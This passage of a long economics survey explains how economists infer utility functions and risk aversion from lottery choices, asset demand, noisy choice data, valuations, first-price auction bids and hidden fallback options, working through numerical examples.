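The utility functions x^0.9, x and x^1.1 all lead a person to pick A four times, though researchers often call such a person risk-neutral. The choices imply only that an extra dollar between 0.10 and 1.60 is worth, on average, between 0.82 and 1.23 times as much to that person as one between 2.00 and 3.85.

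The coefficients in the third column come from assuming that u is a power function. Take two people who each pick A six times because they have the same ratio of 2. One has u(1.60) = 0.6 and u(2.00) = 0.7, which fits a concave function. The other has 0.3 and 0.85, which doesn't, because their utility rises fastest between 1.60 and 2.00. If offered a sure 1.60 or a coin toss between 0.10 and 3.85, the first takes the sure money and the second takes the toss.

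The choice of utility function family affects predictions even when both functions are concave. Six choices of A also fit constant absolute risk aversion, with a coefficient between 0.30 and 0.52 per dollar, so the original list can't distinguish someone with that kind of utility function from someone with a power function. If every payoff is multiplied by 20, the person with the power function switches at the same row as before, while the person with constant absolute risk aversion picks A in every row except the last, where B pays more for certain.

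### Recovering utility from the demand for assets

An observer with a complete record of how someone's investments respond to prices can recover u without assuming it belongs to a particular family of functions. *Recovering cardinal utility* (Dybvig and Polemarchakis, 1981) proved this for an investor who can hold a riskless asset. *On the Recoverability of Risk and Time Preferences* (Polemarchakis and Selden, 1984) proved a closely related result for people who also decide how much to consume today, and its proof shows where the information about u comes from.

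Suppose the investor holds x₀ units of a riskless asset that pays 1 per unit, and x₁ units of a risky asset that pays a random amount r. At the best portfolio, the price of the risky asset relative to the riskless one equals

S = E[r u′(x₀ + r x₁)] / E[u′(x₀ + r x₁)],

where E stands for the average over the possible values of r. If the investor holds none of the risky asset, u′ is the same in every state and S is simply the mean of r. Differentiating S with respect to x₁ at that point gives

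dS/dx₁ = Var(r) u″(x₀)/u′(x₀) = −Var(r) A(x₀).

So the discount at which the investor will buy a little of the risky asset reveals their absolute risk aversion A at wealth x₀. For example, suppose the asset pays 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its mean and variance are both 1, and an investor with 100 units of the riskless asset buys 2 units of the risky one when its price is 1 percent below its mean payoff. Then 2A is about 0.01, so A is about 0.005 and relative risk aversion at 100 is about 1/2. Repeating the measurement at every level of wealth gives the whole function A, and two integrations then give u, up to its zero and unit.

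The observer needs to know only the mean and variance of one risky asset. The result also assumes that the investor maximizes expected utility, is risk-averse, and has a twice-differentiable u, and that the observer sees demand at every price, or at least at prices close to those at which the investor holds only the riskless asset. If the observer sees demand in only part of the price range, the method recovers u over only the corresponding part of its domain.

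The riskless asset also matters. Polemarchakis and Selden explain that without it, earlier recovery results required the full joint distribution of returns and an analytic utility function, meaning one whose behaviour near any one point determines it everywhere. McLennan (1979) showed in *Examples of Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility functions not recoverable from asset demands* that recovery can fail. Polemarchakis and Selden find that even complete data on saving don't generally identify the utility functions if the only way to save is to buy a single risky asset.

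The observer also has to assume expected utility. Work by Polemarchakis shows that when markets are incomplete, so that investors can't trade a separate claim on every state, asset demand generally can't establish that an investor is risk-averse or maximizes expected utility. Some other kind of preference would lead to the same purchases.

When markets are complete and the law of returns is known, much less varied data can be enough. *Recovery of Preferences from Observed Wealth in a Single Realization* (Dybvig and Rogers, 1997) shows that, in two standard models of investment, an observer can infer u from a single path of an investor's wealth. Its simulations suggest that even five years of noisy monthly observations contain useful information about u.

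### Ever larger sets of choices

No one observes a complete demand function, only a finite number of choices. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) study what happens as the number of choices a person makes between pairs of options grows without limit. At each stage, the observer picks any preference that rationalizes the choices so far. Under three conditions, these preferences converge to a single one, whichever ones the observer picks. If the person has a true preference in the class the observer considers, they converge to that preference.

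One condition is that the options used in the questions eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and that the person eventually faces every pair of those used. The set of possible options must also be mathematically well behaved, and the set of lotteries over a finite list of prizes is.

The remaining condition is that the preferences the observer considers must be locally strict and form a closed class. A preference is locally strict if, whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options arbitrarily close to x and y such that the one near x is strictly preferred to the one near y. This rules out preferences with whole regions of indifference, which would fit any choices made within those regions. The class is closed if a sequence of preferences in it can't converge to one outside it.

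An example from the 2017 paper shows why closedness matters. A person prefers larger numbers between 0 and 1, and the experiment uses numbers from across that range but never 0. An observer who allows any locally strict preference could fit a utility function that equals 1 at 0, falls to 0 at 1/k, and then rises back to 1. If k is large enough, 1/k is smaller than every number used so far, so the function fits all the choices. As k grows, the fitted preferences converge to one that ranks 0 as high as 1. Requiring utility to increase would have ruled these functions out.

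Expected utility over a finite list of prizes satisfies the conditions, as long as the person isn't indifferent between all lotteries. A varied enough set of choices then shrinks the identified set to a single point. For instance, with prizes of 0, 40 and 100, the choices eventually determine u(40) but reveal nothing about the utility of 39 or 41.

Convergence of preferences doesn't guarantee convergence of utility functions. The functions u, u/2, u/3 and so on all represent the same preference, yet they converge to a function that is zero everywhere. Fixing the utilities of two sums of money solves that problem, but Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) show in *Recovering Utility* that even where a theory allows only one utility representation, a sequence of representations can fit larger and larger datasets and converge to the wrong one. They prove that this can't happen when the options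 are acts that pay money and people prefer an act that pays more in every state. In that setting, an observer who can recover an expected-utility preference can also recover both the beliefs and u.

They prove that the values of u converge, which does not imply that its curvature does. The straight-line functions from the bisection example converge in value to the square root, but their relative risk aversion is 0 almost everywhere at every stage. An observer who wants to find R at a particular sum must also assume some smoothness.

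### Allowing for mistakes

Bisection is sensitive to errors because later questions depend on earlier answers. If the square-root person carelessly says 30 instead of 25 in the first round, the observer assigns 30 a utility of 0.5 when its true utility is 0.55. The next round uses gambles that involve 30, so even if the person answers those perfectly, the observer assigns utilities of 0.25 and 0.75 to sums whose true utilities are 0.27 and 0.77.

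The 2017 paper by Chambers and colleagues also covers people who make mistakes. The experimenter draws the pairs at random, and the person has a better than even chance of picking the option they prefer. The observer estimates the person's preference as the one that conflicts with the fewest choices. This estimate converges to the true preference, and the observer doesn't need to know how likely mistakes are or which pairs cause them.

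However, convergence is only guaranteed to happen very slowly. For expected utility with d prizes, the number of choices guaranteed to be enough grows in proportion to 1/η^(8(d − 1)), where η is the error the observer will accept in the utilities. This is the favourable case, in which the chance of a correct choice stays clearly above one half even when the options are almost equally good. With four prizes, as in Holt and Laury's list, halving η multiplies the number by 2^24, or about 17 million. The formula is an upper bound, so far fewer choices may be enough in practice.

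Most applied work instead assumes a specific link between utility and error. If U(X) is the expected utility of lottery X, the probability of choosing X over Y is

F((U(X) − U(Y))/σ),

where F is an increasing function with F(0) = 1/2 and σ is the scale of the noise. If F is the normal distribution function, this is the probit model, and if F is the logistic one, it is the logit model.

Noise of a known form can make choices more informative. Without error, choosing the coin toss over a sure 40 reveals only that the toss has the higher expected utility. With error, if someone chooses the toss 60 percent of the time, the probit model implies that its expected utility is higher by about 0.25σ, so we learn the size of the difference as well as its direction. This extra information comes entirely from assuming F. If σ can vary freely from one pair to another, choosing an option more than half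 the time shows only that it has the higher expected utility.

### When greater risk aversion predicts bolder choices

This model is problematic because a larger coefficient of risk aversion, R, can make risky choices more likely. Suppose people choose between a sure 8 and a coin toss that pays 4 or 12. Let u(x) = x^(1−R)/(1−R), with normal noise and σ = 1.

| Relative risk aversion R | Certainty equivalent of the toss | Probability of choosing the sure 8 |
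|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 7.46 | 57.6% |
| 2 | 6 | 51.7% |
| 5 | 4.74 | 50.0% |

A person with R = 5 would lose the equivalent of 3.26 by taking the toss, yet in the model they still take it half the time. When R is large, this formula makes u almost flat at these sums, so the difference in utility between the two options is tiny compared with the noise, even though the difference in money is large. The same choice frequency can therefore fit two quite different people. If someone chooses the sure 8 in 51.7 percent of trials, R could be 2 or about 0.04.

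Wilcox (2011) and Apesteguia and Ballester (2018) drew attention to this problem for people who share the same noise. In *Risk Aversion Reversals*, Sung and Wincelberg (2026) prove that estimating a separate noise scale for each person doesn't solve it for constant absolute or constant relative risk aversion. They define a reversal as a pair of lotteries, one a mean-preserving spread of the other, where the more risk-averse person chooses the safer lottery less often than the less risk-averse person does.

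In their example, Anne has R = 0.8 and a noise variance of 0.5, while Bob has R = 0.3 and a noise variance of 1. Anne chooses the sure 8 over the coin toss between 4 and 12 with probability 0.60, and Bob with probability 0.57. Tripling all the payoffs raises these probabilities to 0.62 for Anne and 0.65 for Bob. It multiplies utility differences by 3^(1−R), which is 1.25 for Anne and 2.16 for Bob. Since the noise stays the same, Bob's choices become much more precise and Anne's only slightly more. If the payoffs are only doubled, the two are about equally likely to choose the sure amount.

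An analyst who saw only the choices with tripled payoffs would still estimate that Anne is more risk-averse than Bob, even though Bob chooses the safe option more often. If people who are more cautious than others at low stakes don't take more risks than them at higher stakes, the model's estimates will depend on the stakes in the experiment. Bruner's finding that very risk-averse people pick the dominant lottery most consistently also counts against the model's prediction.

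Sung and Wincelberg's proof for arbitrary noise has two steps. The first raises the stakes until the ratio of Bob's utility difference to Anne's is as large as needed. The second replaces the risky lottery with a mixture that usually gives the safe lottery and occasionally the risky one. This shrinks both utility differences by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. For very small differences F is nearly a straight line, so the person with the larger difference, after accounting for the slope of their F, chooses safely more often. If the ratio is high enough, that person is Bob, however much noisier he is than Anne.

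They then identify exactly which utility functions have this problem. Let u_A belong to the more risk-averse person and u_B to the other. Suppose the noise scale can differ between pairs of lotteries but varies continuously with the lotteries. For twice-differentiable functions, reversals are unavoidable if and only if u_B″(x)/u_A″(x) has no upper limit. For power functions with risk-aversion coefficients a > b, the ratio is (b/a)x^(a−b), which grows without limit as x does. Applying the noise to certainty equivalents instead of utilities doesn't prevent reversals.

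If the ratio never exceeds some number k, then k·u_A − u_B is concave. So k times the utility difference between a safer and a riskier lottery for person A, who is more risk-averse, is at least as large as the difference for person B. No reversal can then occur if person B's noise scale is k times person A's.

The result is less of a problem for a single experiment, because its payoffs have an upper limit. For Anne and Bob, the ratio stays below 3.1 for payoffs between 4 and 66, a range that covers all the lotteries in Sung and Wincelberg's example. If Bob's noise scale were 3.1 times Anne's, instead of 1.4 times, Anne would choose the safer lottery at least as often as Bob in every pair within that range. But the theorem still means that extending any estimates of this kind to arbitrarily high stakes will produce a reversal.

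### Changing the utility function or the source of randomness

Sung and Wincelberg recommend keeping the noise model and replacing the utility functions. One option is to write each person's utility as a·f + (1 − a)·g, where f and g are fixed functions and f is more concave. The analyst might choose power functions with the lowest and highest plausible coefficients and estimate only the weight a for each person. Another option is a family with absolute risk aversion of 1/(α + βx), where only α differs between people. In both families u_B″/u_A″ is bounded, so reversals are no longer inevitable, though they can still occur if the more risk-averse person is much noisier.

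An analyst who adopts either of these families, unlike one who uses power functions, assumes that people's risk attitudes become alike at very high stakes, which low-stakes data can't confirm. In a mixture of two power functions, the one with the lower coefficient dominates at large sums, so everyone with some weight on it approaches the same relative risk aversion as stakes rise. In the second family, everyone's relative risk aversion approaches 1/β.

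Apesteguia and Ballester instead keep the power functions and put the randomness in the coefficient, R. In their random parameter model, a person draws a value of R from their own distribution each time they choose, then maximizes expected utility without error. If the safer of two lotteries is better whenever R exceeds some threshold, the probability of choosing it is the probability of drawing an R above that threshold. Shifting the distribution towards higher values therefore never makes a safe choice less likely.

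A random parameter model does a poor job of explaining choices that involve mean-preserving spreads. If every possible R is positive, the person never chooses the spread, but Goeree and García-Pola's subjects did so about 43 percent of the time. Allowing negative values of R explains some of these choices, but then the probability of choosing a spread is the probability that R is negative, regardless of the spread's size. Researchers usually add a small chance that the person picks at random. Sung and Wincelberg point out that with three or more options, the more risk-averse person in a random parameter model can have a riskier mixture of lotteries overall.

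Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that, under the random-preference approach, choice frequencies determine the whole distribution of a person's expected-utility preferences. Suppose the prizes are 0, 50 and 100. The frequency with which someone takes a sure 50 over a chance p of 100 is the probability that u(50) is at least p, so varying p traces out the distribution of u(50). Lin's *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) gives a short proof for any finite number of prizes. Choice frequencies between one fixed lottery and others close to it give the distribution of every weighted sum of the utilities, and those distributions together determine the joint distribution of the utilities.

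This result requires exact frequencies for infinitely many pairs and assumes that all randomness comes from changing preferences. It also depends on expected utility. Lin shows that, among close relatives of expected utility, the result still holds in a model where people are averse to disappointment but fails for weighted expected utility when there are four or more prizes.

### Choices and valuations

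A different kind of inconsistency appears when experimenters measure the same preference in two ways. They can ask someone to choose between a lottery and a sure sum, or ask for the lottery's certainty equivalent and check whether it is above or below that sum. Bisection relies on these valuations. Price lists also count as valuations, since the row where a person switches marks a point of indifference.

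Since Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first compared the two methods in 1971, researchers have mostly found that people look more risk-averse in choices. Some have concluded that people have no stable preferences to measure, and others that one of the methods is biased. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that random error alone can produce the discrepancy.

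Suppose everyone's true certainty equivalent for an even chance of 30 or nothing is 16, and their answers contain normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 6 in choices and 2 in valuations. Then 37 percent choose a sure 14 over the lottery, but only 16 percent value the lottery at less than 14, so people look more risk-averse in choices. If the true certainty equivalent is 12, the figures become 63 percent for choices and 84 percent for valuations, so people look more risk-averse in valuations. In both cases, preferences are the same under the two methods, and the results differ only because the larger errors in choices move the percentage closer to 50.

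O'Donoghue and colleagues therefore test whether the two percentages fall on the same side of 50, rather than using the usual test of whether they are equal. If errors are symmetric, and preferences are symmetric across people and independent of the errors, stable preferences imply that the percentages fall on the same side of 50, but not that they are equal. The researchers apply their test to 323 experiments from the earlier literature and 424 from two recent studies in which the same people made choices and gave valuations.

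| Result | Earlier literature | Two recent studies |
|---|---|---|
| More people prefer the safer option in choices than in valuations | 72% | 80% |
| Data reject equal percentages (two-sided test) | 67% | 55% |
| Data reject percentages on the same side of 50 | 20% | 12% |
| Data reject stable preferences when only the errors must be symmetric | 3% | 0% |

Most of the evidence that seemed to contradict stable preferences is therefore compatible with them. But the weaker tests would miss many real differences because they allow so many combinations of percentages. Linking each person's choices to their own valuations gives a more powerful test.

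Suppose the average certainty equivalent for a lottery is 10 and someone reports 14. Part of the gap is probably error, so their true value probably lies between 10 and 14, and they should choose a sure 14 over the lottery more than half the time. By the same reasoning, someone who reports 6 should choose a sure 6 less than half the time. In the linked data, O'Donoghue and colleagues looked at people who were offered roughly the amount they had stated. They found that 63 percent chose the safer option when the amount was above average, as predicted, but 55 percent also did when it was below average, where the prediction was under 50 percent.

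The researchers then assumed that preferences and errors are normally distributed and estimated the average preference in choices and in valuations separately. They rejected the hypothesis that the two averages were equal in about 80 percent of 84 groups of experiments. The differences had no consistent direction overall, with choices implying greater risk aversion in 54 percent of the groups under one estimation method and 48 percent under another. Choices tended to imply more risk aversion when people compared a sure sum with a two-outcome lottery, while valuations tended to imply more when the lottery had three outcomes. When both options were two-outcome lotteries, there was no systematic difference.

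Some of these rejections may reflect the normality assumption rather than unstable preferences. Measured relative to their group's average, the valuations are skewed, with the median 2.77 dollars above the mean. Still, a simple bias towards caution in choices doesn't easily explain the pattern across types of lottery. An observer who combines certainty equivalents with direct choices can't assume that both measure the same u.

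## Bids in first-price auctions

So far, the observer has known what each option pays. In an auction, the observer sees what people bid but not what the object is worth to them, and so doesn't know how much they would gain by winning.

### What a bid reveals

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder secretly submits one bid. The highest bidder gets the object and pays their bid, and the others pay nothing. Suppose n bidders have the same utility function. Each knows their own value v for the object, and these values are independent. Let U(x) be the utility of gaining x from the auction, with U(0) = 0. For a bidder with wealth w, U(x) is u(w + x) − u(w).

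A higher bid is more likely to win but leaves a smaller gain. An observer who has seen many similar auctions knows the distribution of bids, where G(b) is the share of bids below b and g(b) is its density. If the bidders know this distribution too, they believe that a bid of b wins with probability G(b)^(n−1), the chance that all n − 1 rivals bid less. The observer treats this belief as fixed, and it is the same in every auction with the same number of bidders.

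The bidder therefore chooses b to maximize U(v − b)G(b)^(n−1). Raising the bid by a small amount costs U′(v − b)G(b)^(n−1) per unit, because the bidder gains less if they win. It also adds (n − 1)G(b)^(n−2)g(b)U(v − b) per unit, because they win more often. At the best bid the two are equal, which gives

U(v − b)/U′(v − b) = G(b)/((n − 1)g(b)).

The observer can calculate the right-hand side from the bids. Write h(x) for U(x)/U′(x), which increases with x for every concave U and for many convex ones. Solving for the value gives

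v = b + h⁻¹(G(b)/((n − 1)g(b))).

If the observer assumes risk neutrality, h(x) is x, and the formula gives the value behind every bid. But any other admissible U gives a different set of values for the same bids, and the observer has no independent record of the true values to check these against.

### Three risk attitudes behind the same bids

In auctions with two bidders and bids distributed uniformly between 0 and 0.5, G(b) = 2b and g(b) = 2, so the right-hand side of the condition is b. For a power function x^a, h(x) is x/a, so a bidder who bids b has a value of (1 + a)b.

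| Utility function | Risk attitude | Value behind a bid of 0.3 | Range of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| x^0.5 | risk-averse | 0.45 | uniform from 0 to 0.75 |
| x | risk-neutral | 0.60 | uniform from 0 to 1 |
| x^1.5 | risk-seeking | 0.75 | uniform from 0 to 1.25 |

If a rival's bids are uniform between 0 and 0.5, a bidder maximizes (v − b)^a × 2b by bidding v/(1 + a). Dividing the values in the three rows by 1.5, 2 and 2.5 respectively gives bids that are uniform between 0 and 0.5 in every row, so the bidders' beliefs about their rivals are also correct. Risk-averse bidders with modest values, risk-neutral bidders with higher values and risk-seeking bidders with the highest values therefore all produce the same data.

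In this example, every smooth, increasing, concave function fits the bids, so the bids contain no information about the degree of risk aversion. The bids do rule out some extremely convex functions. If U(x) is e^(x²) − 1, for instance, h(x) never exceeds 0.32, so nobody would bid between 0.32 and 0.5.

Knowing bidders' values would reveal their risk attitudes only if the bidders also had the right beliefs about their chances of winning. A risk-neutral bidder who wrongly thinks they face two rivals instead of one maximizes (v − b) × (2b)². This is the square of √(v − b) × 2b, which a bidder with square-root utility and the right belief maximizes, so the two bid the same. A researcher can state the odds in a lottery experiment, but can fix beliefs in an auction only by assuming that bidders have correctly worked out how their rivals bid.

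### What the bids can still rule out

In *Nonparametric Identification of Risk Aversion in First-Price Auctions Under Exclusion Restrictions*, Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2009) prove that when bidders have independent private values and a common utility function, the observed bids don't determine that function. They also show that the model places only weak restrictions on the bids.

In an earlier paper, the same three economists and Sandra Campo showed how to construct an alternative explanation of the same bids. They start with any concave U that fits, choose a number k between 0 and 1, and replace U(x) with U(x/k)^k, rescaled as needed. This replaces h(x) with h(x/k), so the gain behind every bid, v − b, is multiplied by k, and the values are smaller while the bids stay the same. With U(x) = x and k = 1/2, the construction turns the risk-neutral row of the table into the square-root row.

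*Semiparametric Estimation of First-Price Auctions with Risk Averse Bidders* (Campo, Guerre and colleagues, 2002) also shows that the model places few testable restrictions on bids. The bids in an auction must be independent and have the same smooth distribution, with a positive density from the lowest bid to the highest. Any bids that meet these conditions fit both a utility function with constant relative risk aversion and one with constant absolute risk aversion. Multiplying the payoffs by 20 separated these two families in Holt and Laury's experiment, but in an auction the observer can reconcile either family with the bids by changing the values assumed for the bidders.

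The bids can sometimes rule out risk neutrality, however. With two bidders and a power utility function, the implied value is b + aG(b)/g(b), which must rise with b because bidders with higher values bid more. Suppose the density of bids rises so steeply over some range that G/g falls by 3 for each unit increase in b. The implied value then rises only if a is below 1/3, which means relative risk aversion is above 2/3. No linear or convex utility function fits such bids. A risk-neutral bidder just below a cluster of rival bids would gain by bidding slightly more to overtake them, but a very risk-averse bidder already bids almost their full value and has little room to go higher.

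Bids of this kind set a lower limit on risk aversion. Within the power family, they never set an upper limit below 1, because if one power fits the bids, every smaller power does too. Single choices by people whose beliefs the observer didn't know showed the same asymmetry. The observer could explain those choices by adjusting the assumed belief, just as they can explain these bids by adjusting the assumed value.

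### Auctions of different sizes

Guerre and colleagues' remedy is to compare auctions with different numbers of bidders. They assume that the number of bidders affects the bids but not the distribution of values. Economists call this assumption an exclusion restriction.

In the example, a bidder who has utility x^a, values the item at v and faces n − 1 rivals bids (n − 1)v/(n − 1 + a). The three explanations imply the same bids in auctions with two bidders but different bids in larger auctions.

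| Utility function | Highest value | Highest bid, 2 bidders | Highest bid, 3 bidders | Highest bid, 10 bidders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x^0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| x | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| x^1.5 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.07 |

Bids approach values as the number of rivals grows, whatever the bidders' risk attitudes. Risk-averse bidders already bid close to their values against one rival, so extra rivals raise their bids least.

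The observer doesn't have to assume a power function. Take the bidder whose value is higher than a share q of all values. Under the exclusion restriction, this bidder has the same value in both sizes of auction, though they bid more in the larger one. Let r₂ and r₃ be the right-hand side of the bidding condition at their bids b₂ and b₃. Since b₂ + h⁻¹(r₂) and b₃ + h⁻¹(r₃) both equal the value,

h⁻¹(r₂) − h⁻¹(r₃) = b₃ − b₂.

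Suppose bids are uniform up to 0.5 with two bidders and up to 0.6 with three. Then r₂ is 0.5q, r₃ is 0.3q, and the bids differ by 0.1q. For the bidder with the highest value, q is 1, so h⁻¹(0.5) = 0.1 + h⁻¹(0.3). Taking q = 0.6 gives h⁻¹(0.3) = 0.06 + h⁻¹(0.18), and the observer can repeat this step indefinitely. The terms 0.1, 0.06, 0.036 and so on add up to 0.25, so h⁻¹(0.5) is 0.25 and the bidder who offered 0.5 had a value of 0.75. The same calculation for other bids gives h(x) = 2x throughout. Since U′/U is 1/h, U must be the square root function, up to a choice of unit.

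So the utility function is point identified, but only for gains up to 0.25, the largest that any bidder in these auctions stood to make. With a third size of auction, the observer could also test the model, because the values and utility function recovered from the first two sizes predict the bids in the third.

### When the number of bidders depends on the object

The remedy is sensitive to small failures of the exclusion restriction. Suppose bidders have square-root utility, and their values go up to 0.75 in auctions with two bidders but up to 0.83 in auctions with three, because better objects attract more people. The highest bids are then 0.50 and 0.67, the same as for risk-neutral bidders whose values go up to 1 in both auctions. An 11 percent difference in values is therefore enough to make substantially risk-averse bidders look risk-neutral. Risk-neutral bidders can also look risk-averse.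 If their values go up to 1 in the smaller auctions and 0.9 in the larger ones, their highest bids are 0.50 and 0.60, which suggests risk aversion if values are assumed to be the same in both.

Grundl and Zhu (2016), in *Identification and Estimation of Risk Aversion in First-Price Auctions with Unobserved Auction Heterogeneity*, examine when the restriction is reasonable. Bidders decide whether to enter an auction, so the number of bidders is seldom random. The restriction still holds if each potential bidder decides based on a private signal, and if both signals and values are independent across people given everything they all know about the object. The number of rivals who enter is then unrelated to a bidder's own value. The observer must compare auctions of similar objects with the same number of potential bidders, and the bidders must know how many rivals they face when they bid. When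 entry does depend on values, Guerre and colleagues use an additional variable that affects how many people bid but not how much they value the object.

Grundl and Zhu show that the method can still give bounds if values are higher in larger auctions even for similar objects. If the observed bids meet a further condition, the calculation understates risk aversion, so a rejection of risk neutrality remains valid.

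Bidders often know things about an object that the observer doesn't, such as the condition of the trees in a stand of timber. These hidden differences bias the estimate of risk aversion in two directions. If better objects attract more bidders, bids rise more steeply with the number of bidders than they otherwise would, which makes bidders look less risk-averse. But hidden differences also spread the bids out, as risk aversion does, which makes bidders look more risk-averse. Which effect is larger depends on how strongly the number of bidders is related to the hidden quality.

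Grundl and Zhu separate the two influences by using several bids from each auction. An unusually good lot tends to raise all the bids for it, whereas one bidder's unusually high private value doesn't raise the others' bids. The correlation between bids in the same auction therefore shows how much lots differ in ways the observer can't see. The observer can then work out the distribution of bids for each level of hidden quality, and apply Guerre and colleagues' method to auctions of equal quality. Two bids from each auction are enough if hidden quality adds the same amount to everyone's value, or if it multiplies everyone's value by the same factor and relative risk aversion is constant. Without such a structure, Grundl and Zhu's method needs three bids from each auction and further assumptions.

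Grundl and Zhu applied a model with constant relative risk aversion to timber auctions held by the US Forest Service. They found the bidders close to risk-neutral. When they ignored differences between lots that the data didn't record, they rejected risk neutrality. Several earlier studies of Forest Service auctions had found risk aversion without allowing for such differences, so their estimates may partly reflect variation in the timber.

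### Assuming more about utility and values

In one of those studies, Campo and colleagues use observed differences between lots instead of the number of bidders. They assume that U belongs to a known family, such as the power functions. As the two-bidder example shows, this isn't enough, so they also assume that some point in the distribution of values, such as the highest value, is either the same for all lots or varies with their observed features according to a simple formula. The published version, *Semiparametric Estimation of First-Price Auctions with Risk-Averse Bidders* (2011), uses the same assumptions.

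With a power function and a common highest value V, the highest bid B in a two-bidder auction satisfies V − B = a/g(B). Suppose the highest bid for one kind of lot is 0.5, where the density is 2, so V − 0.5 = 0.5a. For another kind of lot, the highest bid is 0.6. If the density there is 2.5, then V − 0.6 = 0.4a, and the two equations give a = 1 and V = 1. If it is 3.33 instead, they give a = 0.5 and V = 0.75. The second equation helps to determine a only because V is assumed to be the same for both kinds of lot, since every a would fit again if V could differ.

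In their 2002 version, Campo and colleagues applied the method to 1,400 bids by sawmills in 378 Forest Service auctions from 1979. They estimated relative risk aversion at 0.606, with a standard error of 0.286, and rejected risk neutrality at the 5 percent level. A 95 percent confidence interval covers nearly all the range from 0 to 1 that the model allows. They treated the gain from the auction as all the money a bidder has, so the estimate isn't comparable with relative risk aversion over a sawmill's total wealth.

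The estimate of the highest value is also a problem. Campo and colleagues put it at 242 dollars per thousand board feet of timber, but the highest bid in the data was 665 dollars and the next two were in the upper 300s. In the model, nobody bids more than their value. The researchers treated the 665-dollar bid as an outlier and chose an estimation method that didn't force the highest value above every bid. Still, at least three bids are too high to fit the estimate, which the researchers need to identify risk aversion.

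The estimate of bidders' risk aversion affects which minimum price is most profitable for the seller. For an average lot with four bidders, Campo and colleagues calculated that this price was about 93 dollars per thousand board feet if bidders were as risk-averse as estimated, and 132 dollars if they were risk-neutral. Risk-averse bidders bid higher, so the seller has less need of a high minimum price.

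### Learning the values from somewhere else

The observer can also get the values from a different kind of auction. In an ascending auction, where the price rises until only one bidder is left, a bidder who knows their value should stay in until the price reaches it, whatever their attitude to risk. The final price is therefore the second-highest value, and from many such prices the observer can work out the distribution of all values. In the two-bidder example, the median price would be 0.22 if values went up to 0.75, 0.29 if they went up to 1, and 0.37 if they went up to 1.25. Once the observer knows the values, they can work out U from the bids in first-price auctions without assuming a family for it.

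The Forest Service sells timber through both ascending and first-price sealed-bid auctions. In a 2008 study, Jingfeng Lu and Isabelle Perrigne used data from both to estimate bidders' utility function. They found that it was concave and that constant relative risk aversion captured its shape only partly. Their method assumes that bidders' values have the same distribution in both formats. This assumption could fail if the Forest Service chose the format according to the timber, or if different sawmills bid in each.

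Experimenters can avoid the problem by assigning each participant a value for the object and promising to buy it back at that price. People in such experiments usually bid more than risk-neutral bidders would. Campo and colleagues put the typical estimate of relative risk aversion from experiments at about 0.5. At that level, someone with a value of 0.6 in the two-bidder example would bid 0.4 instead of 0.3. Overestimating the competition would also raise bids, so experimenters who assign values still need to check what participants believe about their rivals.

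### Bidders who don't know what they are buying

High bids are a sign of risk aversion only when the main risk is losing the auction. Pease and Whitmeyer (2026), in *On Risk Aversion in Auctions*, make this precise using their earlier result about acts whose payoffs lie within the range of another act's payoffs. Suppose an object is worth 100 to a bidder who is choosing between bids of 50 and 60. If the highest rival bid is above 60, the bidder gains nothing either way. If it is below 60, the bidder gains 40 for certain by bidding 60, but by bidding 50 gains 50 if the rival bid is below 50 and nothing otherwise. Greater risk aversion therefore favours the higher bid.

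This argument concerns one bidder with a fixed belief. When all the bidders become more risk-averse, each bidder's belief changes because that bidder's rivals bid differently. Pease and Whitmeyer prove that, under some regularity conditions, equilibrium bids still rise or stay the same at every value, even when the bidders' values are correlated.

If bidders don't know exactly what the object is worth, the effect reverses in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the highest losing bid. Suppose a batch of timber is equally likely to be worth 60 or 100 to a sawmill, and rivals have no information about which. A risk-neutral sawmill bids 80. One with constant absolute risk aversion of 0.05 bids about 71, its certainty equivalent for the batch. A higher bid would only add wins at prices too high to justify the risk.

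The same sawmill would drop out of an ascending auction at 71. Prices in ascending auctions then depend on both U and the values, so an observer generally can't use them to learn the values first and U afterwards. Constant absolute risk aversion is an exception, because a bidder with constant absolute risk aversion acts in both kinds of auction as if the lot were certain to be worth 71.

When the value is uncertain, greater risk aversion no longer always favours the higher bid in a first-price auction. If the sawmill wins with a bid of 65 and the timber turns out to be worth 60, it loses 5. Timber buyers face this risk. Campo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that bidders are unsure how much of each species a lot contains and that they spread their bids across species, which suggests risk aversion.

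## Outside options, background risks and choice sets the observer cannot see

An observer may know every payoff and probability in a choice and still misread it, because the person choosing may be able to walk away from a bad result, may have other money and other risks, or may never have looked at some of the options.

### A fallback after a bad result

Someone with the utility function v(x) = √x chooses a sure 40, which has a utility of 6.3, over a coin toss between 100 and 0, which has an expected utility of 5. Now suppose that once she knows the result, she can swap her prize for a fallback with a utility of k = 5, which is worth 25 in money. The sure 40 still has a utility of 6.3, because she would keep it. If she tosses the coin, she keeps the 100 when she wins and takes the fallback when she loses, so the toss has an expected utility of 7.5 and she chooses it. She would even choose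 it over a sure 55. An observer who saw that choice but didn't know about the fallback would conclude that her utility function couldn't be concave or linear.

If the fallback is available only with probability q, the toss is worth 5 + 2.5q, and she chooses the toss when q is above 0.53.

In general, a person whose fallback has an uncertain utility K acts as if her utility function were

u(x) = E[max(v(x), K)].

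A slightly better prize helps her only if she keeps it. So u rises with v at the rate F(v), the probability that the fallback is worth no more than the prize. She is more likely to keep larger prizes, so this rate never falls as v rises, which makes u a convex transformation of v. By Pratt's theorem, she acts less risk-averse than she is.

Curello and colleagues give bankruptcy, divorce and retraining for a new occupation as examples of such fallbacks. They trace the idea to Adam Smith, who argued in 1776 that limited liability draws people into ventures they would otherwise avoid. Their own theorem adds the converse. Whenever u is less risk-averse than v, there is some fallback that would make a person with utility v choose between lotteries exactly as u predicts. The theorem requires both functions to be bounded above and u never to vary infinitely faster than v. It also requires that the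 fallback not be certain to beat any prize by a margin. (The certain fallback of 5 breaks this last condition, because it makes all sums below 25 equally good.)

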